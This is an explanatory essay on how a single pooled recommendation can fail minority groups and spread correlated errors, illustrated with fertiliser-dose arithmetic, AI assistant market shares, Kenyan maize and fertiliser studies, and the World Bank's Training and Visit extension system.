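# Uniform advice from pooled models: failure in minority contexts and correlated error

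## How shared advice can go wrong in two different ways

Uniform advice is a single recommendation given to people whose conditions differ, such as a ministry's fertiliser dose for a whole province or a standard adult dose of a drug. It often comes from a pooled model, which is a rule or statistical model fitted to combined data from many different groups. Pooling is attractive because data on any one village or trade are scarce and cost money to collect, and a rule based on ten thousand farms will usually work better than one based on twelve. Agricultural agencies and banks have long used pooled models, and firms that sell AI systems now do too.

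Shared advice may suit the ordinary user but fail people in a minority context, meaning conditions (of soil, climate, language, income or custom) that are rare in the data and in which the best action differs from the usual one. Pooling error is the loss a group suffers because its advice fits the average of all groups. Shared advice can also lead to correlated error, meaning mistakes that tend to affect many users at once because they have a common source, such as an adviser they all follow. The two problems are easy to confuse because both seem to follow from everybody getting the same advice, but they arise differently, and fixing one may not fix the other.

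### One dose for every farm

Suppose a region has two kinds of soil. On 90% of the farms the crop does best with 100 kg of nitrogen per hectare. On the other 10%, where the soil is already rich, it does best with 20 kg. The farm agency has to publish one figure. Let a farm's loss be the squared distance between the dose it uses and the dose it needs, so that an error of 20 kg costs four times as much as an error of 10 kg. (The square is a reasonable stand-in for a crop's response, which is nearly flat around the best dose and falls away faster the further one goes from it.)

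Under squared loss, the dose with the lowest average loss is the average of the farms' best doses, 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92 kg, which is not the best dose for any farm in the region. A majority farm that follows this advice is 8 kg short and has a loss of 8² = 64. A minority farm is 72 kg over and has a loss of 72² = 5,184. The average loss across farms is 0.9 × 64 + 0.1 × 5,184 = 576.

For the general form, let p be the minority's share of farms and Δ the gap between the two best doses. The best single figure lies pΔ away from the majority's optimum and (1 − p)Δ away from the minority's. The majority therefore loses p²Δ² per farm, the minority loses (1 − p)²Δ², and the average is

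(1 − p) · p²Δ² + p · (1 − p)²Δ² = p(1 − p)Δ².

With p = 0.1 and Δ = 80 that comes to 0.09 × 6,400 = 576 again. The expression is also the variance of the best dose from farm to farm, which is exactly the variation that one published number cannot follow. What happens as the minority gets rarer, with the gap still at 80 kg, is less comfortable:

| Minority share | Best single dose | Majority farm's loss | Minority farm's loss | Average loss |
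|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 kg | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 10% | 92 kg | 64 | 5,184 | 576 |
| 1% | 99.2 kg | 0.6 | 6,273 | 63 |

The average loss falls by a factor of 25 from the top row to the bottom one, while the loss on a minority farm almost quadruples. An agency that watched only the average would record its best result in the region where a minority farm fares worst. Using squared loss even makes the agency look a little better. If loss were the plain distance in kilograms, the best single dose would be 100 kg, and minority farms would bear all of the loss.

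### What pooling error needs

Pooling error arises and persists when three conditions hold: the best action differs between groups; the adviser lacks either the information that tells the groups apart or enough examples from the smaller one; and whoever judges the adviser goes by its average performance. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) sorts the harms of machine learning (software that derives its rules from example data) by the stage at which they arise, and three of its six categories closely match these conditions.

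The difference between groups corresponds to what they call aggregation bias, in which one model serves groups where the same inputs lead to different outcomes. Their example is diabetes. Levels of HbA1c, the blood measure that doctors use to diagnose and monitor the disease, differ in complicated ways between ethnic groups and between the sexes, so a single model of complications is unlikely to be the best one for any group, even if the data represent all of them equally. More data of the same kind do not help, so if the farm agency surveyed a million farms, it would still get 92 kg, only more precisely. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) likewise counts aggregation bias among the harms that can arise even from an unbiased dataset.

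If every farmer could report their soil type, the agency would print two figures, 100 and 20, and the loss would disappear. Often, though, the agency knows the soil type but has hardly any trials on the rare soil. Suresh and Guttag point out that representative sampling doesn't prevent this problem, because a group that makes up 5% of the population will make up about 5% of a perfect sample, and the model will be less reliable for that group. Samples are often not even representative. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million images, came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China, and a classifier trained on it did worse at recognising, for instance, a bridegroom in pictures from Pakistan or India.

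The number of trials a minority group needs before separate advice beats pooled advice depends on how much the groups differ. Suppose one field trial estimates the best dose for the rare soil with a standard error of 50 kg. A separate recommendation based on m trials then has an expected loss of 2,500/m, while the pooled figure gives a minority farm a loss of 5,184, so even one trial on the rare soil beats the pooled advice on average. If the rare soil needed 90 kg instead of 20, the pooled figure would be 99 kg and the minority's loss only 81, and a separate recommendation would need 31 trials to do better. Pooling therefore works well when groups differ a little and badly when they differ a lot. Methods such as multitask learning fall between pooling and separate estimation, fitting a separate rule for each group while letting the groups share what they have in common.

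Advice that varies from person to person can still have this problem. *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) notes that when models predict the effect of an action for each individual, their errors need not cancel out within a group or be similar in size across groups. For example, a personalised dose can still be systematically too high on one kind of soil.

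Judging by the average differs a little from the other two conditions, since it explains why the loss persists more than why it arises. In Suresh and Guttag's example, commercial facial analysis systems did drastically worse on dark-skinned women, who made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common test sets. A system that failed on every one of them could still have scored above 95% on the second set. The natural correction is to look at the worst-group result, the adviser's performance in the group it serves worst, but this does not by itself supply the missing information. If the agency still cannot tell the soils apart, the best it can do for the worst-off farm is recommend 60 kg, midway between the optima. Every farm then loses 1,600, up from an average of 576. The worst-group result is useful mainly because it gives the agency a reason to test the soil.

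### Errors in common

With only one soil, every farm needs the same dose. The advice is right on average, but it can be wrong in any given season. Farm i's error is z + uᵢ. The common part z affects everybody's advice and might come from a wrong rainfall forecast or a mistake in converting soil readings to doses. The private part uᵢ affects only one farm and might come from a soil sample taken from the wrong corner of the field. Both parts average zero over many seasons, and the private parts are independent of each other and of z. Let σ² be the variance of one farm's error, and let ρ, the common-error share, be the fraction of that variance that comes from z. This fraction is also the correlation between any two farms' errors. Belgaid (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation*, uses this split to study what happens when farms share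 a fertiliser model.

Averaging over n farms leaves z as it was, because every farm has the same one. The private parts partly cancel, and the variance of their average is their own variance divided by n. The variance of the average error is therefore

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Suppose the errors on 10,000 farms each have a standard deviation of σ = 100 kg, which is implausibly large for a dose of this size but simplifies the arithmetic. With ρ = 0, the average error has a standard deviation of 1 kg, because farms that use far too much nearly offset those that use far too little. With ρ = 0.25, the value Belgaid assumes for illustration, the standard deviation is about 50 kg, the same as for four independent farms. Adding more farms would barely reduce this, because averaging shrinks only the independent part of the error. Even a common-error share of 1%, which would be hard to notice by comparing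 one farm with the next, raises the standard deviation of the average tenfold, to about 10 kg.

Correlation between farms' errors does not by itself raise the expected loss, but it makes the loss vary more from year to year. Each farm's expected squared error is σ² = 10,000 whatever the value of ρ, and expected losses add up regardless of how they move together. If the errors follow the bell curve and ρ = 0, the average loss per farm stays within about 300 of 10,000 in nearly every season. With ρ = 0.25 it is roughly 7,500 + z², where z is the part of the error common to all farms. When z is near zero, the average loss is about 7,500, which is lower than independent errors would produce in nearly any season. In roughly one season in 22, z exceeds 100 kg in one direction or the other, and the average loss is above 17,500.

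### When a bad year costs more than its share

That spread matters only if a large loss that hits everyone together is worse than the same losses scattered over many years. It can be worse when users are coupled, meaning that one user's mistake adds to another's loss through a link such as prices, pests or shared reserves. For example, a river dilutes the excess nitrogen from a single farm, but if all the farms in the valley use too much in the same spring, the runoff may ruin the water for everybody downstream.

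Belgaid represents the link with a penalty on the square of the average error, with a weight λ for its strength. Expected loss per farm then becomes

σ²[1 + λ(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)].

With λ = 1 and 10,000 farms, the expected loss is 10,001 if errors are independent and about 12,501 if the common-error share ρ is 0.25. With λ = 0, ρ has no effect, and moving farms from the most accurate model to less accurate ones brings no gain. The square is a convenient assumption, and real links may be milder or more severe. Some work in the opposite direction, because grain prices tend to rise when a whole region's harvest falls short, which passes part of the farmers' loss on to buyers.

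Reserves can run out even where farms have no other dealings with each other. Suppose the losses above are in money and a mutual insurance fund can pay 12,000 per farm in any one season. If errors are independent, the fund will practically never fall short. With ρ = 0.25, it falls short whenever the common part of the error exceeds 67 kg in either direction, which happens in about 18 seasons out of 100. Farmers who go unpaid may have to sell animals or land, which can cost them far more than the amount the fund failed to pay.

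Algorithmic monoculture is the usual name for the modern form of the problem, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or on algorithms that share components. The name comes from farming, where planting a single variety lets one disease damage the whole crop, as a leaf blight did to American corn in 1970. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) accept that the comparison is obvious but don't treat it as decisive, and the arithmetic above supports them. The comparison holds only where failures spread, as the disease does, or where many failures at once do extra harm, as when a granary is left empty.

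Hedden and Raghavan also argue that the number of advisers does not determine the size of the common error. Separate algorithms tend to err together because their makers train them on overlapping data, and a single adviser can have a small common error if it combines many independent judgements. In their hiring simulations with 1,000 candidates, a shared algorithm that averaged the assessments of many independent ones picked better candidates than the separate algorithms did. A shared algorithm no more accurate than any one of the separate ones did worst. In the farm example, averaging the doses of four equally good, independent models and sending every farm the result cuts the variance of the common error to a quarter. Dividing the farms among the four models would do the same, but averaging also makes each farm's advice more accurate. Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether anyone could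 build such a combination in practice, since it means redoing the work of every adviser in it.

### Either failure without the other

In the 92 kg example, pooling error is severe but coupling has no effect. Nine farms in ten use 8 kg too little and one in ten uses 72 kg too much, so the average error is −7.2 + 7.2 = 0. The region buys the right total amount of fertiliser, and no fund faces an unexpected loss, because the same farms suffer the same loss every year. Now suppose every farm needs 100 kg and a bad rainfall forecast pushes the advice to 150 kg. There is no minority context, yet every farm loses 2,500 in the same season and the region uses 50% more fertiliser than it needs.

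Each remedy addresses only one of the two problems. Printing a separate dose for each soil removes the pooling error, but if both doses depend on the same forecast, an error in it will still affect both. Sending half the farms to a second agency may halve the variance of the common error, but if that agency fitted its model to the same pooled records, it will also recommend 92 kg, and the minority farm will still lose 5,184.

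### Why so much advice now comes from so few sources

A large AI model is expensive to build but comparatively cheap to offer to one more user, which favours a few models with very many users each. OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 1.2 billion in September 2026 (*ChatGPT koristi više od 1,2 milijarde ljudi svake nedelje*, 2026). In October, ChatGPT had 55.7% of visits to generative-AI websites, Google's Gemini 24.2% and Anthropic's Claude 11.5%, about 91% in total, according to data from the traffic analyst Similarweb reported by 林 (2026) in *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半*. Those figures exclude phone apps, where the market researcher Sensor Tower found the same three in the lead, with a combined share of about 84% at the end of May. Google also builds Gemini into its search engine, browser and Android phone software, so many people come across it without having chosen an AI adviser.

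These shares measure how many people one firm's mistake could reach. They are weak evidence about ρ, because an assistant may give different answers to farmers who describe different fields, and rival assistants may give the same wrong answer.

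## Hybrid maize and fertiliser packages in sub-Saharan Africa

The Green Revolution was the spread of high-yielding crop varieties through much of Asia and Latin America from the mid-1960s. The first successes were short-stemmed wheat and rice, which yielded far more than older varieties, chiefly on irrigated land and with plenty of fertiliser. Evenson and Gollin (2001), in *The Green Revolution at the End of the Twentieth Century*, counted more than 8,000 releases of new varieties in eleven food crops between 1965 and 1998. Using a model of world agricultural trade, they estimated that if breeding had brought developing countries no gains, food crop prices in 1999 would have been 35 to 66% higher and malnutrition would have affected 32 to 42 million more young children. In *Assessing the impact of the green revolution, 1960 to 2000* (2003), they noted that consumers generally gained from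 cheaper food, but farmers gained only where their costs fell by more than their prices.

Sub-Saharan Africa benefited later and less from crop breeding than other regions did. In the 1970s and 1980s crop breeding contributed roughly 1% a year to agricultural growth in Asia and only about a quarter as much in Africa. Even in the 1990s Africa got about half of what other regions did. Evenson and Gollin attribute this largely to research programmes in the 1960s and 1970s that tried to take a short cut by releasing Asian and Latin American varieties in Africa instead of breeding from plants that already suited African conditions. Few farmers grew them, except for the wheat varieties. Breeders also had much less to start from in sorghum, millet and cassava than in wheat and rice. Varieties bred elsewhere had also failed in the United States, where hybrid corn reached Alabama about 20 years after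 Iowa because Iowa's hybrids were of no use there and Alabama had to breed its own. Even in India the first short-stemmed rices would have suited only about 35% of the rice land, and later varieties with added resistance to pests and disease raised the share above 80%.

### The official package on farmers' own plots

Kenya at first did better than most of the region. Its earliest maize hybrid spread faster than hybrids had in the American Corn Belt in the 1930s and 1940s, according to *Maize Hybrid Change on Household Farms in Kenya*. Hybrid seed comes from crossing selected parent lines, and farmers have to buy it every season because the grain they save and replant keeps little of the extra yield. The agriculture ministry recommended hybrid seed and fertiliser together because the two had raised yields by 40 to 100% on experimental farms. Yet only about 60% of Kenyan farmers used them in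 2004. In a sample from Busia, a poor district in the west, 24% had used fertiliser in the past year and 17% had used hybrid seed.

*How High are Rates of Return to Fertilizer?* (Duflo, Kremer and Robinson, 2008) reports trials run on ordinary farms in Busia over six growing seasons from July 2000, to find out whether such farmers were passing up an easy profit. Farmers were picked at random from lists of parents at local schools, and field staff marked out three small adjacent plots on each farm. On one plot the farmer grew maize as usual, with traditional seed and no fertiliser. Another got a top dressing, which is nitrogen fertiliser applied when the plants are knee high. In the first two trials the third plot got the ministry's full package of hybrid seed, a second fertiliser at planting and the top dressing. The treatments were assigned to plots at random. Later trials compared doses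 of a quarter, a half and one teaspoon (the official recommendation) per planting hole. The project paid for the inputs, and staff weighed each plot's harvest with the farmer.

| Treatment | Average rise in yield | Average return over the season | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ teaspoon top dressing | 28% | 4.8% | −27.7% |
| ½ teaspoon top dressing | 48% | 36.0% | 23.9% |
| 1 teaspoon top dressing | 63% | −10.8% | −16.9% |
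| Full official package | 91% | −38.9% | −49.4% |

The return is the value of the extra maize minus the cost of the inputs, as a percentage of that cost. A farmer who spent 100 shillings on the package would have harvested only about 61 shillings' worth of extra maize, while the same amount spent on the half-teaspoon dose would have produced 136 shillings' worth. If anything, these figures overstate the return to fertiliser, because Duflo and colleagues valued the maize at the high price it reaches just before the next harvest, and a farmer who sold straight after harvest would have earned less.

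Based on the table, the official dose appears to lose money on its second half-teaspoon. If the first half-teaspoon costs 100 shillings and brings in 136, and a whole teaspoon costs 200 and brings in 178, then the second half brings in only 42 shillings for another 100. This is approximate because not all farmers tried both doses. The quarter-teaspoon estimate has a standard error of 39 percentage points, so it is almost uninformative, and the loss on the full teaspoon is small enough to be chance. The loss on the package comes from only 85 farms but is nearly four times its standard error.

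The ministry was therefore right about yields, which its package nearly doubled on ordinary farms, much as it had on experimental ones. But its evidence had not established whether the extra maize would cover the cost of the inputs on a small farm, and in Busia it did not.

The package lost money even for the average farmer in the sample, so this failure is different from pooling error. Duflo and colleagues also found little sign that returns to the top dressing differed much between farms. Education, income, land and past experience with fertiliser did not predict a farmer's return, and among the 61 farmers who took part twice, the return in one trial did not predict the return in the next. If that is right, the ministry could have done much better in Busia by replacing its recommendation with another one for all farmers. But the plots were tiny and the measured returns very noisy, which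 makes real differences hard to see, and a study of one district cannot show how districts differ.

### Soils that respond and soils that don't

Marenya and Barrett (2009), in *State-conditional Fertilizer Yield Response on Western Kenyan Farms*, found that fertiliser was profitable on average, but that on roughly one-third of the maize plots the soil was so degraded that more fertiliser cost more than it brought in. These soils had too little organic matter, the decayed remains of plants and animals. Without enough of it, crops take up less of the nutrients in fertiliser, and nitrogen is no longer what limits growth. Marenya and Barrett therefore modelled the yield on each plot as the smaller of two amounts, one that the nitrogen supply allows and one that the soil's carbon (the usual measure of organic matter) allows.

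Their companion paper, *The effect of soil quality on fertilizer use rates among smallholder farmers* (2009), describes data from 260 households in seven villages, with laboratory tests of soil from 445 plots. Marenya and Barrett estimated from the data that farmers' behaviour changed most sharply at a soil carbon level of 2.7%. Farmers used an average of 3.4 kg of nitrogen on plots below that level and 8.0 kg on plots above it. Only 3% of plots got the recommended 20 kg per hectare or more. Without laboratory tests, farmers were distinguishing good soil from bad fairly well, and most were right to disregard the official rate on the bad soil.

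The farm example in the previous section assumed that a rare, rich soil needed less fertiliser. Here the worn-out soils should get less, at least until the farmer has restored them with manure or crop waste. An adviser who reasoned that poor soil must need more fertiliser would make things worse, especially for poorer farmers, who mostly work the degraded plots and are least able to bear the loss. In *Fertilizers may not help poorest African farmers*, Ramanujan (2009) quotes Christopher Barrett as saying that "fertilizer promotion policy doesn't help the poorest farmers very much."

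These results come from farmers' recollections of their own choices, not from an experiment, so part of the difference between soils may reflect differences between the people who farm them. Work in other countries supports the general pattern, though. *Fertilizer response and nitrogen use efficiency in African smallholder maize farms*, a review of 71 publications, found that fertilised plots yielded twice as much as unfertilised ones on average, but 18% of plots in sub-Saharan Africa outside Kenya did not respond to fertiliser. It also notes that advisers still issue blanket recommendations across whole climatic zones.

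The soil carbon level at which maize starts to respond to fertiliser varies from place to place. *An in-depth examination of maize yield response to fertilizer in Central Malawi* puts it at 0.94%, about a third of the Kenyan figure, and also finds thresholds for sandiness and for weeding within four weeks of planting. *Understanding Fertilizer Effectiveness and Adoption on Maize in Zambia*, which covers 1,453 fields, found that acidity matters as well as organic matter. Applying a soil rule from western Kenya in Malawi would repeat the mistake of the blanket dose, because it would mean advising many farmers to stop using fertiliser that is profitable on their soils.

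Whether fertiliser is worth using also depends on prices. In a Tanzanian sample, *The Role of Active Soil Carbon* counted the plots on which fertiliser returned at least one and a half times its cost. When the price of maize was 0.15 of the price of nitrogen, 71% of the plots met that threshold, but at 0.12 only 30% did. A recommendation can therefore be right for most farmers when an agency issues it and wrong for most of them two seasons later, even if their soils haven't changed.

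### Who never plants hybrid seed

*Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption* (Suri, 2009), a working paper published as a journal article in 2011, is about how the gain from hybrid maize differs between farmers across Kenya. The data came from repeated surveys of about 1,200 households in the maize-growing areas between 1997 and 2004. The gain is hard to measure because nobody observes the same farmer growing both hybrid and non-hybrid seed in the same season, and farmers who choose hybrid may be better farmers or have better land.

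Suri's answer is to split a farmer's productivity into two parts. One part, τ, helps equally with any seed. The other, θ, counts for more with one seed than with the other. Leaving rainfall and other inputs aside, and measuring yields in logarithms, farmer i gets

ordinary seed: τᵢ + θᵢ
hybrid seed: β + τᵢ + (1 + φ)θᵢ

so the gain from switching to hybrid is β + φθᵢ. Here β is the average gain, and φ says how the gain changes with a farmer's θ. If φ is zero, everyone gains the same. If it is negative, the farmers who do worst with ordinary seed gain most from hybrid.

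To estimate φ, Suri uses the fact that a farmer's seed choice in 2004 cannot change the 1997 harvest, so any relation between the two must reflect what kind of farmer makes that choice. Comparing these relations for farmers who planted hybrid in both years, only one or neither gives enough equations to solve for φ and to predict θ for each type of farmer.

The estimate of φ was negative. The average gain from hybrid was about 60%, before counting the cost and trouble of getting the seed, but gains varied widely. Households that planted hybrid in every survey had fairly high gains. Households that switched back and forth, at least 30% of the total, gained almost nothing from it. The largest gains, about 150%, would have gone to the roughly one-fifth of households that never planted hybrid during the study.

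Suri explains that last result by distance, although it looks like strong evidence that non-adopters were making a mistake. The households with the highest predicted gains lived further from fertiliser sellers, roads and public transport. The state had fixed one price for hybrid seed across the country, so traders could not charge extra for carrying it to remote villages, and few took it there. After the cost of reaching a supplier, little of these farmers' large predicted gain was left.

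The estimate for the never-adopters needs some caution because it is projected from other farmers' experience. The results are also clearest when Suri leaves out two of the 22 districts, both of which had many adult deaths during the study period. A separate calculation used distance to the nearest fertiliser seller to isolate the farmers who don't plant hybrid because of that distance. It gave gains of 150 to 200%, which lends the estimate some support, provided that remoteness doesn't affect yields in other ways.

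Suri's finding that the farmers with the lowest yields would gain most from hybrid seed is in tension with the soil studies, since Marenya and Barrett found that the poorest soils gain least from fertiliser. Both can be true, since a farmer may have low yields because the soil is exhausted or because the village is far from a shop. Suri's survey also covered most of maize-growing Kenya, while Marenya and Barrett covered seven villages. The two causes of low yields need different remedies. Farmers with exhausted soil need different advice, because promoting fertiliser does little for them, while remote farmers already get the right advice but cannot get the seed.

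### Mistaken farmers or mistaken advice

Some farmers are misinformed. In one Tanzanian region, 80% of farmers surveyed thought the fertiliser in local markets was low quality, but tests had found a problem in fewer than 1% of samples, according to J-PAL's *Building Trust in Fertilizer Quality Among Farmers in Tanzania*. Learning also takes time. In *The complexity of multidimensional learning in agriculture* (2024), farmers tried new inputs and practices on trial plots. Their profits did not rise at first and may have fallen, but they kept experimenting, and profits improved gradually over six seasons. A one-season trial may therefore undervalue a package.

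However, ignorance is a weak explanation for Kenya as a whole. About 90% of households in Suri's sample had planted hybrid at some point, having first tried it about 19 years earlier on average, and only about 0.3% of those using traditional seed said they were still experimenting. Suri also argues that adoption had been flat for a decade, which is not the usual pattern when farmers are still learning. That argument is less secure, since *Maize Hybrid Change on Household Farms in Kenya* cites survey data in which adoption and yields were both rising. The fact that fertiliser use in western Kenya followed soil quality is stronger evidence against ignorance.

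The half-teaspoon dose is the strongest evidence that farmers were wrong to go without fertiliser. It would have raised the net income from an average maize field by about 15%, more than a month's farm wages, yet most farmers in Busia used no fertiliser at all. In *Nudging Farmers to Use Fertilizer*, Duflo, Kremer and Robinson say they think many of these farmers meant to buy it and put it off. They model farmers with present bias, a tendency to give too much weight to immediate expense and effort. Such a farmer puts off buying fertiliser after harvest, when there is money in the house, and is too impatient to spend on it by the time the crop needs it. In their experiment, an offer to deliver fertiliser at full price right after harvest raised the share of farmers using it by at least 33%, about as much as halving the price would have. Free delivery later, when the crop needed top dressing,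 had no effect.

Farmers in the same experiment who bought at full price after harvest did not need a loan, so a lack of credit cannot be the full explanation, although a household that struggles to keep cash until planting may be hard to distinguish from an impatient one. Suri found that 41% of households had tried to borrow in 2004, that 83% of those succeeded, and that access to credit was not correlated with the predicted gains from hybrid maize. Suri concedes that households expecting a refusal may never apply. Marenya and Barrett found that cash and credit affected fertiliser use on the better soils but not on the poorer ones. They also found that use increased only where an extra unit of fertiliser returned about twice its price, which suggests that even on good land farmers face costs beyond the purchase price.

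Risk seems to matter less, at least in Busia. The standard deviation of a plot's revenue after input costs was 39 shillings without fertiliser and 42 with it, and the gains from fertiliser were not concentrated in years that were good anyway. The trial farmers had not paid for the inputs, though, so the experiment could not show how they would feel about risking their own money. Suri notes that other researchers found fear of a very poor harvest could account for low fertiliser use in Ethiopia.

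On this evidence, farmers in Busia were wrong not to buy a little fertiliser, which would have been profitable, and the ministry was wrong to recommend its package. Procrastination may well explain why so few farmers bought a little fertiliser, but it cannot explain why they ignored the package, since on the trial's figures ignoring it was the right decision. An official who counted both as failure to adopt would have concluded that farmers needed more persuasion.

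### The second attempt

The Alliance for a Green Revolution in Africa (AGRA), which the Rockefeller and Gates foundations set up to bring improved seed, fertiliser and markets to small farms, had received about $1 billion by 2020. An independent evaluation in 2021 found that it had missed its goal of higher incomes and better food security for 9 million smallholders, though its work had reached more than 10 million. In Tanzania, one of its main recipients, neither maize yields nor the use of improved seed and fertiliser had risen meaningfully.

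Tobin, Makombore and colleagues (2026), in *On Repeat?*, suggest that AGRA misjudged what farmers were trying to do. Its model assumes that small farms are run as businesses to increase profit. The researchers tested the Russian economist Alexander Chayanov's idea that a farm family weighs its needs against the drudgery of meeting them, so its decisions depend on how many workers and mouths to feed it has. In a national survey with 4,481 people who managed plots in 2014 and 2015, women farmed less land than men and worked about six more days per season, after adjusting for land and other differences. In households headed by women, each additional member was associated with about two more days of work by each woman managing a plot.

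University of Vermont's *New UVM study challenges core assumptions behind Africa's Green Revolution efforts* goes further and presents labour as a stronger influence on production than access to inputs. The regressions can't establish this, because they show only associations and the survey has no data on land quality. Tobin and colleagues also did not measure returns to fertiliser. Still, labour could plausibly explain why the same advice works on one farm and fails on the next. In Malawi, fertiliser worked much better where farmers weeded within four weeks of planting, and a household without enough workers in those weeks would get little from it on any soil.

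### How much of this was pooling error

The first condition for pooling error, that the best action differs between groups, clearly holds for soil and probably for labour. The second, that the adviser cannot tell the groups apart or has too few examples of one, holds in much of the historical record. In the 1960s and 1970s, breeders had few locally adapted plants to work from. Kenya's government did vary its recommendations by region, as Suri notes, but soil carbon varies between neighbours and has to be measured in a laboratory, so regional recommendations cannot account for it. Trials have since tested plot-by-plot advice as a way to fill that gap, but in one Tanzanian case the gains faded, as the University of Illinois' *Tanzania fertilizer use increased after intervention, but changes were not sustained* reports.

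The third condition, judging by the average, hid the problem in two ways. Fertiliser was profitable on average in Marenya and Barrett's villages, so a ministry that looked only at the average would have had no reason to look for the one-third of plots where it was unprofitable. The average can also misrepresent the typical farm. In Busia the package raised yields by 91% on average but by only 49% on the median farm, because a few farms did extremely well. But the package's main fault in Busia was that it lost money for most farmers. That came from judging it by yield instead of profit, and better data on minority soils would not have fixed it.

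The losses were mostly confined to the farms that made them. A Kenyan farmer who overspent on fertiliser did not harm the neighbours by doing so, and too few farmers followed the full recommendation for a shared mistake to strain markets or lenders. The wider harm came through prices, and it fell on farmers who had no suitable new varieties. As Evenson and Gollin point out, Alabama's corn growers lost money in the 20 years they waited for suitable hybrids, because other states were producing more cheaply and the price of corn fell. African farmers lost money in the same way for much longer.

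## The Training and Visit extension system and trials of tailored advice

In most developing countries, an agricultural extension service takes the ministry's recommendations, such as a fertiliser package, to farmers. Its government advisers visit villages, hold meetings and set up demonstrations. Anderson and Feder (2004), in *Agricultural Extension*, estimate that the world has nearly a million extension workers, more than 90% of them in developing countries. Their work is hard to organise because farms are small and far apart, many farmers cannot read, and what a farmer needs to know varies with soil, altitude and income even within one area. An agent can meet only a few farmers in person and tends to pick those with larger farms and more money, who can offer something in return and are more likely to do well.

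From the mid-1970s the World Bank promoted one design for these services, called Training and Visit (T&V). Evenson credits it to Daniel Benor, an Israeli extension specialist, and two colleagues, and considers it perhaps the biggest change in extension management in four decades. Counts of the countries that adopted it range from over 40 to more than 70.

### A fortnightly timetable

Village agents have often had many duties besides giving advice, such as collecting statistics, handling loan applications and distributing seed and fertiliser. T&V gave them a single task and a strict schedule. *Training and visit extension* (Benor and Baxter, 1984) set out the system for the World Bank. Agents were meant to "visit farmers frequently and regularly with relevant technical messages" and carry farmers' problems back to researchers.

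Every two weeks, specialists trained the agents in a few messages. Each agent then followed a fixed route through the villages, explaining the messages to selected "contact farmers", who were supposed to adopt the advice and pass it on to their neighbours. Several levels of supervisors, in a single line of command, checked that agents kept to the schedule, and once a season the staff met researchers at a workshop. According to *Adjusting extension models to the way farmers learn*, an agent covered about 800 farm families, of which about 80 supplied a contact farmer. Most contact farmers were well-to-do and had larger farms.

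Uniform messages suited this arrangement because an agent with modest training could learn a few standard points in a day, and a supervisor could easily check whether the agent had turned up to deliver them. But the design also relied on researchers having something new and useful for farmers every two weeks, and on neighbours being willing to copy the contact farmer.

### Wheat in northwest India

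The best-known evidence for T&V comes from a comparison of two adjacent areas in northwest India: Karnal, which had adopted T&V, and Kairana, which still had an older form of extension. Feder, Slade and Lau (1987), in *Does Agricultural Extension Pay?*, found that after four years wheat yields were 9.33% higher in the T&V area. They calculated that the area had already been 3.01% ahead at the start, which leaves a gain of about six percentage points. From this they estimated a high probability that the extra money spent on T&V had earned a return of at least 15%. Farmers in Karnal also saw more of the agents and thought well of the change, according to a companion report, Feder, Lau and Slade's *The impact of agricultural extension*.

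The estimate assumes that without T&V the gap between the two areas would have stayed at 3%. The survey covered many farms but only two areas, so anything else that helped Karnal over those four years, such as a better supply of fertiliser, would look like an effect of extension. Conditions may also have been unusually favourable. Anderson and Feder argue that extension has the most effect soon after a new technology appears, when few farmers know about it, and that the effect shrinks as farmers learn about it in other ways. They note that studies of T&V in Pakistan and Kenya, done after a longer period, found no significant effect.

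### Kenya

Kenya tried T&V in two districts in 1982 and then, with money from the first of two World Bank projects, extended it within three years to about 90% of the country's arable land. That left evaluators with almost no districts for comparison. They can't determine T&V's effect from national harvest figures either. Maize yields grew by 6.3% a year before 1982 and 5% a year afterwards, but the difference is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for rainfall.

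In the 1990s, Bindlish and Evenson used a 1990 household survey to estimate that T&V had earned very high returns in Kenya. Gautam and Anderson (1999) reanalyzed the same data in *Reconsidering the evidence on returns to T&V extension in Kenya*. After they corrected errors in processing and measurement, the result was much less robust, and once they allowed for differences between regions, they could not establish a positive return. Because the government had placed more agents in more productive areas, comparing districts using a single year's survey may attribute the effects of better land to the agents. The reanalysis leaves open whether T&V had any effect.

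In *Agricultural Extension*, an evaluation for the World Bank, Gautam (2000) tried to avoid this problem by following the same households over time. In 1997, interviewers returned to as many families from the 1990 survey as they could find, some of whom had also answered questions in 1982. A Kenyan university institute ran the interviews so that farmers would not associate them with the ministry or the Bank. Gautam found no significant effect of extension on farm productivity. Production had grown faster in the areas that were less productive in 1982, while the ministry had continued to assign more staff to the more productive areas.

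The service had also reached very few farmers. The World Bank's *Agricultural Extension* (1999), a summary of the evaluation, reports that only 7% of contact farmers and 2% of all farmers met an agent at least once a month in their own or a neighbour's field. Agents were supposed to see 20 to 30% of farmers that often. Most farmers got their information at *barazas*, public meetings called by a local official, which T&V was supposed to replace. In 1996 the Bank suspended its payments, and a lack of funds seriously disrupted field work for almost the whole year, but 60% of contact farmers and 88% of other farmers noticed no change in the service.

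These numbers limit what we can learn from Kenya about uniform advice. If agents regularly met only one farmer in fifty, even perfect advice would have been unlikely to raise the average yield much unless it spread widely among farmers. It apparently did not, since contact farmers communicated little with other farmers.

### What brought the system down

Cost is the best-supported explanation for the end of T&V. In *The rise and fall of training and visit extension*, Anderson, Feder and Ganguly (2006) attribute its disappearance mainly to running costs that governments could not meet from their own budgets. T&V needed more staff than the systems it replaced and cost 25 to 40% more. In Kenya, spending on extension rose from $3.92 per farm household in 1982 to $13.29 in the late 1990s, both in 1991 dollars. Gautam found that many farmers would have paid something for the service, but much less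 than it cost the government, and that they wanted fewer visits than the timetable prescribed. Anderson and Feder write that in many countries, budgets returned to their old level when World Bank funding ended, which was too low to sustain the system.

Governments would not pay partly because the effect of advice on a harvest is hard to separate from rain, prices and everything else, so politicians could not point to results as they could with a new road or irrigation canal. The same difficulty weakened supervision and accountability within the service. Under T&V, supervisors could check whether an agent had visited a village on the right day, but nobody checked whether the advice was useful. Only farmers could judge that easily, and they had no influence over an agent's pay or prospects.

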